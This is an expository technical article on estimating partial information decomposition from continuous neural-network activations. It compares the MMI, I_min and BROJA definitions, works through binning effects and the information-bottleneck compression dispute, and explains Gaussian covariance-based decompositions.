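# Estimating synergy and redundancy from high-dimensional continuous neural activations

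## What is being estimated

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that several variables, called sources, jointly provide about another variable, called the target, into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. With two sources, information is redundant if either source alone provides it, unique if only one of them does, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast between synergy and redundancy with two letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, a reader with only one of them learns nothing, so the message is synergistic. If both letters hold the same plain text, the message is redundant.

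*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the framework and applied it to small discrete systems with known probabilities. Neuroscientists adopted it to study groups of neurons, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to activations, the numbers that the units of an artificial neural network produce as it processes an input. A decomposition of activations is hard to estimate because they are continuous, a large network has an enormous number of them, and researchers know their distribution only from samples. The correct value, against which any estimate must be judged, is also partly a matter of choice.

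### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

```
H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)
```

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a variable with eight equally likely values has three, and a variable that never changes has none. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable, here the target M, when an observer learns another:

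```
I(M;X) = H(M) − H(M|X) = Σ p(m,x) log₂ [ p(m,x) / (p(m) p(x)) ]
```

H(M|X) is the average uncertainty about M that remains after observing X. Mutual information is symmetric and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it is positive even for nonlinear relationships that a correlation coefficient would miss. The joint information I(M;X,Y) is the mutual information between M and the pair (X,Y), treated as one variable.

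For continuous variables, an integral over probability densities replaces the sum. Entropy in the strict sense is then infinite, but as Barrett (2014) points out in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, differences between entropies still make sense, so mutual information, which is such a difference, does too. Noiseless activations are an exception because their mutual information can be infinite.

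### Three equations and four unknowns

With two sources X and Y, the joint information has four parts, which the literature calls atoms: redundancy R, the unique information U_X and U_Y of each source, and synergy S. (Three sources already give 18 atoms.) The atoms have to add up as follows:

```
I(M;X,Y) = R + U_X + U_Y + S
I(M;X)   = R + U_X
I(M;Y)   = R + U_Y
```

The quantities on the left are ordinary mutual informations. Synergy appears only in the first line because neither source provides it alone. Most authors also require that no atom be negative and that R and S stay the same when X and Y are swapped.

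Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example in which every kind of information shows up separately. Take four independent fair bits A, B, C and Z, and let

```
M = [A, B, C]      X = [A, B, C xor Z]      Y = [B, Z]
```

where xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. Only X contains A, so X has one bit of unique information. Both sources contain B, which makes one bit of redundancy. C is the interesting one. An observer who sees only X gets C xor Z, which looks like a coin toss unrelated to C, and an observer who sees only Y gets Z, which really is unrelated to C. An observer of both can combine them again, since (C xor Z) xor Z = C. That is one bit of synergy. Y has no unique information, because its other bit, Z, is not part of the target.

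Now try to get the same answer from the equations. The mutual informations are I(M;X) = 2, I(M;Y) = 1 and I(M;X,Y) = 3 bits. Putting these in leaves one number r free:

```
R = r      U_X = 2 − r      U_Y = 1 − r      S = r
```

Any r from 0 to 1 satisfies all three equations without a negative atom. Setting r = 1 gives the intuitive result. Setting r = 0 gives X two bits of unique information and Y one, with no redundancy or synergy. This is clearly wrong because both sources contain B, but the equations have no term for that fact. An additional rule is needed to compute one atom from the probability distribution, and the other three then follow by subtraction. In this literature, a definition of PID is such a rule.

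### Three definitions

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 definitions and find no consensus on which is best. Three of them matter most here.

The simplest is the minimum-mutual-information definition, or MMI, which Barrett proposed for Gaussian variables:

```
R = min { I(M;X), I(M;Y) }
```

Under MMI, the source with less information about the target has no unique information, and synergy is what that source adds for an observer who already has the stronger one. MMI takes little computation because it needs only the three mutual informations. Its weakness is that it compares the amounts of information but not their content.

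I_min, Williams and Beer's original measure, computes how much each source reduces the surprise of each target value. It then takes the smallest reduction for each value and averages these minima.

The third definition comes from Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*. The field calls it BROJA after its five authors, or the ~-PID. (Griffith and Koch arrived at the same measure independently.) Consider every joint distribution Q of M, X and Y that reproduces the observed distribution of the pair (M,X) and the observed distribution of the pair (M,Y). Call this set Δ. Its members differ only in how the two sources depend on each other once M is fixed. The union information is the smallest joint information that any member of Δ yields, and synergy is the surplus of the real system over it:

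```
I∪ = min over Q in Δ of I_Q(M;X,Y)      S = I(M;X,Y) − I∪
```

In the bit example, we can replace C xor Z in X with a fresh coin toss W. The distribution of (M,X) stays the same because C xor Z already behaved like a fresh coin toss, and the distribution of (M,Y) is also unchanged. The joint information falls from three bits to two, and it cannot fall further because X alone supplies two. The union information is therefore two bits and the synergy is one bit, which matches the intuitive answer.

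The argument for BROJA is based on decision problems in which an agent picks an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the value of the target. Bertschinger and colleagues hold that X has unique information with respect to Y if and only if, in at least one such problem, an agent who sees X can get a higher average reward than an agent who sees Y. A theorem of David Blackwell makes this checkable, because it implies that X has no unique information exactly when adding noise to Y can reproduce X's relation to the target. BROJA's unique information is zero in exactly these cases.

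### Only the split is in dispute

Subtract the second and third equations from the first, and the unique terms drop out:

```
I(M;X,Y) − I(M;X) − I(M;Y) = S − R
```

This difference is the co-information. It contains only mutual informations, so its value does not depend on how redundancy and synergy are defined. Barrett calls it net synergy, and Williams and Beer use the older name interaction information. Bertschinger et al. and Liardi et al. define co-information with the opposite sign, as redundancy minus synergy.

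Neuroscientists long used co-information as their measure of synergy. Williams and Beer showed that synergy and redundancy can cancel in this measure when a system contains both. The bit example has a co-information of zero, the same as a system in which the sources carry no information. Redundancy cannot be negative under any of the definitions above, so a positive co-information is still a lower bound on synergy. Similarly, the magnitude of a negative co-information is a lower bound on redundancy.

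Four small systems show how much the definitions can disagree even though this difference is fixed. The first is xor, where X and Y are independent fair bits and the target is M = X xor Y. The second is the bit example. The third is the two-bit copy, where X and Y are again independent fair bits and the target is the pair M = (X,Y). The fourth comes from Williams and Beer. Its target M takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, X shows whether M is 2, and Y shows whether M is 1. The values below follow from the definitions and are given in bits as redundancy/synergy.

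| System | Co-information (S − R) | I_min | MMI | BROJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xor | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Bit example | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Two-bit copy | 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Three-valued target | −0.25 | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.25 / 0 |

The last row gives three values for the synergy: 2/3, 1/3 and 0 bits. All three are exact, so more data would not make them agree.

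Researchers have disagreed about the two-bit copy from the start. Harder and colleagues raised it against I_min, which assigns a full bit of redundancy to two independent sources. MMI does the same, since each source carries one bit. BROJA gives each source one unique bit, which is what most people expect. Liardi and colleagues set out a reply to the objection. The target's four values could equally be labelled A, B, C and D, and information measures should not depend on labels. With those labels, it is no longer obvious that the sources concern two separate parts of the target, and some authors argue that even independent sources can share information about it by ruling out the same possibilities.

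The disagreement has limits. Since neither U_X nor U_Y may be negative, R cannot exceed the smaller of the two single-source informations. MMI sets R to this maximum, so it gives the largest redundancy and the largest synergy that any nonnegative decomposition allows. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that BROJA gives the smallest redundancy and the smallest synergy among all continuous, nonnegative definitions that share one further property. I_min and MMI both have this property, which the next part explains. A system with synergy under BROJA therefore has at least as much under I_min and MMI, but a system with synergy under MMI may have none under BROJA.

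### What redundancy and synergy depend on

Redundancy and unique information depend only on the distributions of the pairs (M,X) and (M,Y), while synergy depends on the full joint distribution of all three variables. For MMI this follows directly from the formula. For BROJA it holds because all the joint distributions in Δ have the same two pair distributions, so the minimum over Δ is the same whichever of them is the true one.

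A small example shows what the property implies. Let the target be a fair bit, and let each of two sources be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, so that each carries 0.53 bits about the target. If the sources always err together, they are identical, and the joint information is 0.53 bits, all of it redundant. If they err independently, the joint information rises to 0.74 bits, because an observer who sees them agree can be much more confident. Under BROJA, MMI and I_min, redundancy stays at 0.53 bits and the additional 0.21 bits count as synergy. Synergy in this technical sense therefore includes the ordinary benefit of having two noisy readings instead of one. It does not require a hidden code like the one in the xor example, and a high value does not by itself show that two units compute something together.

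Not everyone accepts the property. Liardi and colleagues compare 19 definitions and find that 9 satisfy it. They report two objections from the literature. The first is that the minimisation in BROJA can create correlations between the sources that the real system does not have, which would inflate redundancy. The second is that the decision problem behind the property is too narrow, because the property fails in more general games between agents. Bertschinger and colleagues, however, consider it natural for synergy to capture exactly what the pairs leave out.

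If the target and both sources take ten values each, estimating redundancy requires two tables of 100 probabilities, and estimating synergy requires one table of 1,000. Both estimates use the same samples, so the larger table has on average a tenth as many samples per entry.

### Sources, targets and samples in a network

In activations recorded over many inputs, a source is usually the activation of one unit or a summary of a group of units. The target may be the correct label, the network's output, the next token of a text or the activity of another unit. A sample is one simultaneous reading of the target and both sources. For an image classifier, this is normally one image. In neuroscience, it is typically one stimulus presentation, or one time point when the recording has no trials (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information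 decompositions*).

A trained network usually gives the same activations for the same input, so the probabilities in the formulas describe how the inputs are chosen. A different set of prompts can therefore change the true redundancy and synergy even if the network doesn't change.

Researchers make these choices very differently. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, study pairs of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. A head outputs a vector at each token, and they record only that vector's length across the 100 tokens of a generated response. They then decompose the information that two heads' activity at one moment carries about the same two heads' activity later. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield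 Networks* (2025) instead takes the output of a single neuron as the target.

In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, the two sources are a neuron's inputs. One comes from the other neurons, and the other carries the desired value.

The choice of target matters because the atoms, unlike co-information, depend on which variable is the target. In the three-valued system above, X and Y have a third of a bit of synergy about M under I_min. If X is the target instead, with M and Y as sources, the synergy is zero under every nonnegative definition, since M already determines X. Synergy can also vanish when the target is the whole input of a noiseless network. The input fixes every activation, so the two pair distributions are compatible with only one joint distribution, and BROJA synergy is zero for every pair of units, whatever the network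 has learned. MMI synergy can still be positive for the same pair.

The definition is the second choice that can change a reported value. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that the attention-head study uses MMI redundancy. Another study of language models, *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), uses BROJA. When two studies use different definitions, a difference in synergy between them may not reflect a difference between the models. Riedl and Rosas think no definition is best in every setting. They advise choosing one based on the problem and the type of data, since some definitions exist only for discrete variables.

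The third element is the estimator, which uses samples to approximate the number that a definition assigns to a known distribution. The most direct approach, the plugin estimate, puts the observed frequencies or covariances into the definition's formula. Lorenz and colleagues simulated two neurons whose spike counts ran from 1 to 4 with equal probability, regardless of which of two stimuli was present. The true joint information is zero, so every atom is zero under BROJA, MMI and I_min. Plugin estimates from 100 trials nevertheless show synergy, because chance irregularities in a small sample look like dependence on the stimulus. This error comes entirely from the estimator, so switching definitions would not remove it.

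Binning, the usual first step with continuous data, does not fit neatly into this scheme because it changes the variables being decomposed, though an analyst may think of it as part of the estimator. If activations are sorted into four bins, the estimate converges with unlimited samples to the decomposition of the four-valued variables, which can differ from that of the original activations.

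## Binning continuous activations

To bin an activation, an analyst divides its range into intervals and replaces each value with the number of the interval that contains it. This makes the activation discrete, so the analyst can count how often each combination of bins occurs and apply any definition of PID to the resulting table. Analysts bin partly for convenience and partly because, in a network that computes without noise, some of the mutual informations in the decomposition are infinite without binning or added noise.

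### Infinite information in noiseless networks

Let X be the input of a network and L the output of one of its layers. If both are continuous, their mutual information is

```
I(X;L) = h(L) − h(L|X)
```

where h is the entropy computed from probability densities. A noiseless layer gives exactly one output for each input. Given X, the density of L is therefore a spike of zero width, whose entropy is minus infinity, and the difference comes out as plus infinity. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, give this argument, and Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a proof that covers many common activation functions. The reason is that a real number has endless digits. As Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, a noiseless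 network can store information about its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even in a layer with few neurons.

Treating the dataset as the whole population avoids the infinity, but gives nearly the same value for every layer. If N inputs are equally likely, the input has an entropy of log₂ N bits, and a layer carries all of them unless two inputs produce exactly the same activations, which rarely happens. With 4,096 inputs, nearly every layer carries 12 bits about the input, both before and after training. A layer's information about the class label is always finite, since it cannot exceed the label's entropy, but on a fixed dataset it is also constant as long as every input produces different activations.

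Digital hardware has finite precision, so every activation is already discrete. Saxe and colleagues note that single precision amounts to about 2³² bins per unit. These bins are fine enough to separate almost all inputs, so the information stays at log₂ N.

The information is finite, however, if the units take only a few values or if the network adds noise as part of its normal operation.

In a decomposition, the total mutual information is infinite when the sources together determine a continuous target. *Signed and Unsigned Partial Information Decompositions of Continuous Network Interactions* (Milzman and Lyzinski, 2021) analyzes the case T = aX₁ + bX₂, where X₁ and X₂ are Gaussian and b is larger than a. Under I_min, the synergy is infinite and the other three atoms are finite. For independent sources with a = 1 and b = 2, the paper's formulas give 0.16 bits of redundancy, one bit of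 unique information in X₂ and none in X₁. A neuron's full set of inputs also determines its output, so the information they carry about it is infinite too. If the target is a class label, every atom is finite under a nonnegative definition.

Binning removes the infinity because a variable with K bins has an entropy of at most log₂ K bits. Adding noise to the recorded activations also removes it. Geiger shows that the two methods are closely related, because the standard deviation of the noise and the width of a bin both set the distance below which two activations count as the same. In either case, the finite value depends on a distance that the analyst chose and the network does not use.

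### Choosing the bins

Geiger illustrates the effect of bin size with 512 inputs from four equally common classes, which a two-unit layer maps to four separate clusters of points. If the bins are so small that each point has its own, the binned layer carries log₂ 512 = 9 bits about the input. If each cluster has its own bin, the same points give two bits, the entropy of the class label. If all four clusters fall into one large bin, they give zero bits. Enlarging the bins has the same effect as shrinking all the activations, so with a fixed grid, a change of scale can appear as a loss of information.

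The simplest grid has bins of equal width. It suits tanh units because their outputs are known in advance to lie between −1 and 1. It works less well for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their activations have no upper limit. One very large activation widens every bin, and the ordinary values may then fall into only a few of them.

Quantile binning sets the boundaries so that each bin holds the same share of the samples. The bins depend only on the order of the values, so any strictly increasing function, such as tanh or a change of scale, leaves the binned table unchanged. Equal-width bins lack this property. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh et al., 2021) proves that the exact BROJA atoms are likewise unchanged by invertible rescaling of single variables. But ReLU units are a problem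 for quantile bins too. If a unit is zero for 60% of inputs, those inputs are tied and must all go in the same bin.

The analyst must also decide whether to set the range separately for each unit, once for a layer, or once for the whole of training. For ReLU networks, Saxe and colleagues first trained the network, then found the smallest and largest activations over all units and all epochs (passes through the training data), and divided that range into 100 equal bins. All epochs thus share one scale, but units with small activations use only a small share of the bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead adapts the bins to the distribution of the activity. The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the same network, as the dispute described below shows.

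The choice of bin count depends largely on the number of samples. With K bins per variable, two sources and a target have K³ possible combinations. Milzman and Lyzinski used three equal-width bins for simulated systems with 200 samples each, which gives 27 combinations. Thirty bins would give 27,000. More bins preserve more detail but also increase the limited-sampling bias. The number of states grows much faster when a source consists of several units. Ten units with 30 bins each have about 6 × 10¹⁴ joint states, so nearly every sample falls in its own state, and the estimated entropy is close to log₂ N for N samples, regardless of what the network has learned.

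Finally, the bins can be part of the network. If its units can output only a few levels during training and use, the network computes with the discrete variables themselves, and their mutual information is finite without further assumptions. A similar argument sometimes supports binning after the fact. Milzman and Lyzinski remark that biologists often think of gene regulation as logic with several levels, so a few levels per gene may be a reasonable model of the system. Applying this argument to an ordinary network with continuous activations would require separate evidence.

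### How bins change the atoms

A small example shows how much depends on the bins. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables and let the target be

```
T = X₁ + X₂ + noise of variance s
```

The exact mutual informations are those of Gaussian variables:

```
I(T;X₁,X₂) = ½ log₂(1 + 2/s)
I(T;X₁) = I(T;X₂) = ½ log₂[(2+s)/(1+s)]
```

The two single-source informations are equal, so under MMI both consist entirely of redundancy, and the synergy is

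```
S = ½ log₂(1 + 2/s) − ½ log₂[(2+s)/(1+s)] = ½ log₂(1 + 1/s)
```

At s = 1 this is 0.5 bits. When s is small, each fourfold reduction in the noise adds about one bit of synergy, without limit. The redundancy never exceeds 0.5 bits.

We now set s = 0 and replace all three variables with their signs, which is the same as using two equally populated bins. If X₁ and X₂ have the same sign, T must have it too. If their signs differ, T is equally likely to be positive or negative. The two cases are equally common, so the sources together determine the sign of T half the time and provide no information about it otherwise, which makes the joint information 0.5 bits. The sign of one source alone matches the sign of T three times out of four, so it provides 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. This is the redundancy, and the remaining 0.311 bits are synergy.

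The same calculation for other noise levels gives the following values in bits, with redundancy before the slash and synergy after it:

| Noise variance s | Exact variables | Signs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 / 3.33 | 0.19 / 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 / infinite | 0.19 / 0.31 |

Neither the choice of definition nor sampling error causes these differences. BROJA and I_min give the same values as MMI because both sources have the same relation to the target, and the table is computed from exact probabilities. Between the second row and the third, the exact synergy goes from 3.33 bits to infinity, while the synergy of the signs rises by less than 0.01 bits because two bins are too coarse to capture the change. Binning also changes the ratio of synergy to redundancy, which at s = 0.01 is almost 7 for the exact variables and 1.6 for the signs.

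Finer bins do not lead to a stable answer when s = 0. Milzman and Lyzinski use the general definition of mutual information, which is the upper limit of its values over all possible binnings. In this example the limit is infinite for the joint information and 0.5 bits for each source alone. As the bins get finer, redundancy therefore settles at 0.5 bits and synergy keeps growing. With even a little noise, both would converge.

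Binning discards detail, so it can never increase a mutual information. It can still overestimate synergy, because synergy is a difference between mutual informations and binning may reduce the part that is subtracted.

Suppose a unit's activations cluster around four equally common levels, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The target is 1 for the two middle levels and 0 for the outer two, and a second unit indicates whether the level is odd. The first unit determines the target and the second alone carries no information about it, so the one bit of information is unique to the first unit and the synergy is zero. If levels 0 and 1 are then put in one bin and levels 2 and 3 in another, neither unit alone carries any information about the target. Together they still determine it, because the bin and the odd-or-even value identify the level. Binning has therefore created one bit of synergy under every nonnegative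 definition.

### The dispute over compression

The best-documented result that came from binning concerns mutual information rather than PID. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the information bottleneck theory, according to which a good layer keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest. They estimated each layer's information about the input and about the label throughout training and plotted one against the other, in what is now called the information plane. At first, both quantities rose. Then, in a much longer phase called compression, the information about the input fell. They believed compression was why trained networks do well on new data, and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

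Their network had tanh units in layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and learned to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. To get finite values, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code and then changed the activation function. With ReLU units and 100 equal bins, the information about the input rose throughout training. They traced the difference to the way tanh levels off at both ends, using a single hidden unit that computes tanh(wX) from a standard normal input X. With 30 equal bins, the binned activation carries about 1 bit about X at w = 0.01, 4.9 bits at w = 1 and 1.2 bits at w = 100. All the activations lie in the two bins next to zero at w = 0.01, and almost all lie in the two outermost bins at w = 100. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information in such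 a unit rises and then falls. But the exact information is infinite at all three weights, because tanh(wX) is an invertible function of X.

They then measured their original tanh network with two other grids, keeping the network and its training the same. The first grid spaced the bins evenly in the unit's net input, the sum that enters the tanh function, which makes the activation bins very narrow near −1 and 1. With this grid, compression disappeared in most layers. The second grid used full machine precision. Most layers then stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest ones, near the output, lost information at the very end of training.

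A better estimator would still have required an assumption about noise. Saxe and colleagues also tried a kernel density estimator, which treats the activations as a mixture of Gaussians, and a method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. Both again showed compression for tanh and none for ReLU, but both assume added noise, which has much the same effect as equal bins. For purely linear networks, Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information exactly after assuming a noise level, but the result still depended on that level. Halving the weights into a linear hidden layer and doubling the weights out of it lowers the calculated information without changing the network's output.

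Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other claims. Compression in tanh networks was just as strong when they trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted, and some networks that did not compress did well on new data.

Goldfeld and colleagues asked what the original curves had measured if not mutual information. For the same tanh network, they found that the curves flattened at 12 bits as the bins became small. They also built networks in which every hidden unit adds Gaussian noise to its output, both during and after training, so that the information about the input is finite and is a property of the network itself. A little noise made no practical difference to accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The noiseless network made 50 errors on average, and networks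 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 and 0.1 made 50 and 51. The network with noise of standard deviation 0.5 made about 2,200.

In these noisy networks, the information about the input sometimes fell during training and sometimes did not. In both cases it tracked how strongly inputs of the same class clustered. As the activations for two inputs move closer together, the noise makes them harder to tell apart, and the information falls. Noiseless networks form similar clusters, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned information tracks them. The original curves therefore showed a real change in the arrangement of the activations, but it had been mislabeled as a change in information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's later dissertation, also reports the link between compression and clustering as an established result.

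Estimation is still hard when the noise is part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For one of their small networks, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. They used 4 million after checking that the estimate had stopped changing.

The claim that ReLU networks do not compress also depends on the bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* compares fixed and adaptive bins on a single ReLU network and finds that fixed bins consistently underestimate compression. Geiger reviewed 20 studies of the information plane, of which five found no compression and nine found inconsistent results. The studies used different networks, data and estimators, and Geiger argues that plots from different estimators are not directly comparable.

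Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided arbitrary bins by training 375 networks with hidden units that output only 0 or 1. The information is then finite, but the number of samples still limits which layers they can measure, because a layer of d binary units has 2^d possible states. By their criterion, about 800 samples suffice for seven units and 10,000 for ten. In a simulation with 1,000 samples and known entropy, the plugin estimate fell below the true value from about seven or eight units and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger raise the same sampling objection to an earlier study of networks with 8-bit activations, which had found compression in tanh networks. Eight 8-bit units have about 10¹⁹ joint states and would require some 10³⁵ samples.

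Within the reliable range, compression was common. In a large majority of the experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. The rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy varied from −0.76 to 0.86 across datasets and architectures, where a negative value means that more compressed layers went with better accuracy. One likely reason for this inconsistency is that the total does not distinguish between losing information about irrelevant details and losing information about the task.

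The binary networks also cast doubt on the first phase of the original plots, the initial rise in information about the input. In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger show, this information was highest in the first epoch. They suggest that the rise in ordinary networks may come from the bins. Small initial weights produce small activations, which occupy only a few bins, whereas a binary unit with random weights already switches between its two values.

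So compression does occur in networks whose information is finite, but the falling curves of noiseless tanh networks did not show a loss of mutual information, and nobody has established that compression causes good performance on new data. Binning can distort a PID in the same way. If two sources and their target pass through increasingly steep tanh functions, 30 equal-width bins eventually record little more than their signs. In the noiseless sum example, the measured synergy would then approach 0.311 bits, although the exact atoms would not have changed. A trend in binned synergy during training is therefore weak evidence of a real change in synergy unless it also appears with quantile bins or another grid that such rescaling does not affect.

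### A binned decomposition checked against a continuous one

Pakman and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons for PID. They developed an estimator of BROJA atoms for continuous variables and checked it against a standard program for discrete ones. The comparison used two simple models of a neuron with output Y and two correlated Gaussian inputs:

```
Model 1:  Y = tanh(w₁X₁ + w₂X₂)
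Model 2:  Y = X₁² / (0.1 + w₁X₁² + w₂X₂²)
```

They set the correlation between the inputs to 0.3 and w₁ to 0.5, varied w₂, and plotted each atom as a fraction of the joint information. In the first model, the continuous estimator assigned all the unique information to the input with the larger weight, and redundancy and synergy both peaked where the weights were equal. In the second model, X₂ had almost no unique information, but its weight changed the amount of synergy.

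For the discrete version, they divided each input's range from −8 to 8 into 16 segments of equal width and represented each segment by its midpoint. They calculated the probability of each pair of segments directly from the Gaussian density, so the discrete version had no sampling error. They divided the output into three equally populated segments. The discrete atoms followed the same pattern as the continuous ones in both models.

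This agreement supports the continuous estimator, as intended, but it is weaker evidence for binning in general. Pakman and colleagues describe the scheme as one that leads to qualitative agreement, and they do not report how other schemes performed. The input grid is also effectively coarser than 16 segments, because six of them contain 99.7% of the values of an input with unit variance. In the first model, it also matters that the output segments are equally populated. With such segments, the tanh function has no effect on the result, just as it has none on the exact atoms. With three equal-width segments, the size of the weights would have affected which values fell in the outer two.

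The comparison also cannot validate any amount in bits. In both models the inputs determine the output, so the exact joint information is infinite. After quantization, the midpoints of the two input segments determine which of the three segments the output falls in, and the joint information is about log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for every value of w₂. With ten output segments it would have been about 3.3 bits. The continuous estimator gives a finite total because it fits smooth distributions to 3,000 samples. The two methods agree on how the fractions rise and fall as the weight changes.

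## Gaussian decompositions computed from covariances

An analyst can avoid binning continuous data by assuming a form for their distribution, usually a joint Gaussian. The mutual information between Gaussian variables doesn't depend on their means, so a decomposition needs only the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. For three units, this matrix has six distinct entries, compared with 1,000 in a probability table with ten bins per unit. For three groups of 20 units, it has 1,830, compared with 10⁶⁰ in the table. However, the result describes a Gaussian with those covariances, which may differ from the distribution that produced the data.

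### Information as a ratio of determinants

The entropy of a Gaussian vector depends only on its dimension and on the determinant of its covariance matrix, a single number that grows with the volume over which the points spread. Write Σ_M for the covariance of the target and Γ_X for the covariance that remains once an observer knows X. Then

```
I(M;X) = ½ log₂ ( det Σ_M / det Γ_X )
Γ_X = Σ_M − Σ_MX Σ_X⁻¹ Σ_XM
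```

where Σ_MX holds the covariances between the coordinates of M and those of X. The joint information has the same form, with Γ_XY, the covariance that remains given both sources, in place of Γ_X. For a single target variable and a single source variable with correlation ρ, the formula reduces to −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits and a correlation of 0.9 gives 1.20 bits.

Γ_X is also the covariance of the residuals from a linear regression of M on X. Gaussian information therefore measures, in bits, how well a linear regression predicts the target. If the data are Gaussian, no other method predicts better, and the formula gives the full mutual information. Otherwise, the formula treats everything the regression misses as noise.

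A ReLU unit with a standard normal input has no noise, so its output carries infinite information about the input. But the correlation between input and output is 0.86, so the Gaussian formula gives 0.95 bits. Like binning, the Gaussian fit gives a finite value by introducing imprecision that the network does not have. The fit leaves no errors only when the relation is exactly linear, and then the determinant of Γ_X is zero and the formula gives infinite information.

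### One-dimensional targets

Barrett proved that BROJA and MMI coincide when the variables are jointly Gaussian and the target M is one-dimensional. In this case, a source carries the same information about M as a single noisy reading of M, however many units the source contains. Adding the right amount of noise to the less noisy of two such readings gives it the same relation to M as the noisier one. By Blackwell's criterion, the noisier source therefore has no unique information, so all of its information about M is redundant. As Lorenz and colleagues note, every PID whose redundancy and unique information depend only on the two source–target distributions also reduces to MMI in this case.

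With a one-dimensional target, at least one source always has zero unique information under the Gaussian model, whatever the data look like. This is why all the single-source information came out as redundant in the earlier example T = X₁ + X₂ + noise, although the inputs are independent. If one input has a larger weight, it has all the unique information. Pakman and colleagues necessarily found this pattern in their tanh neuron, because tanh is invertible and its argument was a Gaussian sum. A study that fits a Gaussian to a single output unit and two groups of hidden units cannot find that both groups have unique information about the output.

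The model also restricts the forms synergy can take. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with a target M of unit variance. In one example, a Gaussian version of the two noisy copies discussed earlier, each source is M plus independent noise of unit variance. Each carries 0.5 bits about M, and the second source adds 0.29 bits of synergy. In another example, X is again M plus noise, while Y contains only noise that correlates with the noise in X. Y alone carries no information about M, but it lets an observer subtract part of X's noise. With a correlation of 0.9, X has 0.5 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.82 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the synergy grows without limit.

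Unlike xor, a Gaussian system cannot have synergy alone. If neither source has any covariance with the target, the pair has none either, so Γ_XY equals Σ_M and the joint information is zero. Venkatesh and colleagues can only approach pure synergy, by making the noise in the second example so large that X alone carries almost no information, although the difference X − Y still recovers M.

### Vector targets

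When the target has several dimensions, one source may be more informative about some of them and the other source about the rest. Both sources can then have unique information, and computing BROJA requires a minimisation. The minimisation can vary only the covariances between X and Y, because the two source–target distributions fix the rest of the covariance matrix.

Venkatesh and colleagues write each source as a linear function of the target plus noise:

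```
X = H_X M + N_X      Y = H_Y M + N_Y
```

They rescale the variables so that M, N_X and N_Y each have uncorrelated coordinates with unit variance. The unknown is then the matrix C of correlations between the two noises, and the union information is the smallest possible value of

```
½ log₂ det( I + H_Yᵀ H_Y + Bᵀ S⁻¹ B )
with B = H_X − C H_Y  and  S = I − C Cᵀ
```

In one dimension, suppose X has a gain of 3 and Y has a gain of 1. With independent noises (C = 0), the determinant is 11 and the information is 1.73 bits. With C = 1/3, the determinant falls to 10 and the information to 1.66 bits, which is what X provides alone. At this correlation, Y is a weaker copy of X with added noise, so it adds no information. The minimum therefore agrees with Barrett's result.

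In higher dimensions, the method searches iteratively, moving C at each step in a direction that lowers the information. If the new C does not give a valid covariance matrix, a projection sets the negative eigenvalues of the joint noise covariance to zero and rescales the result. The search ends when the value has changed by less than 10⁻⁶ relative to each of the last 20 steps, or after 10,000 steps. For two sources of 20 units each, there are 400 unknown correlations, which is manageable. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the method by joining independent copies of a small system until each variable had 128 dimensions. Every atom should double when the system doubles, and the relative errors stayed below 10⁻⁶.

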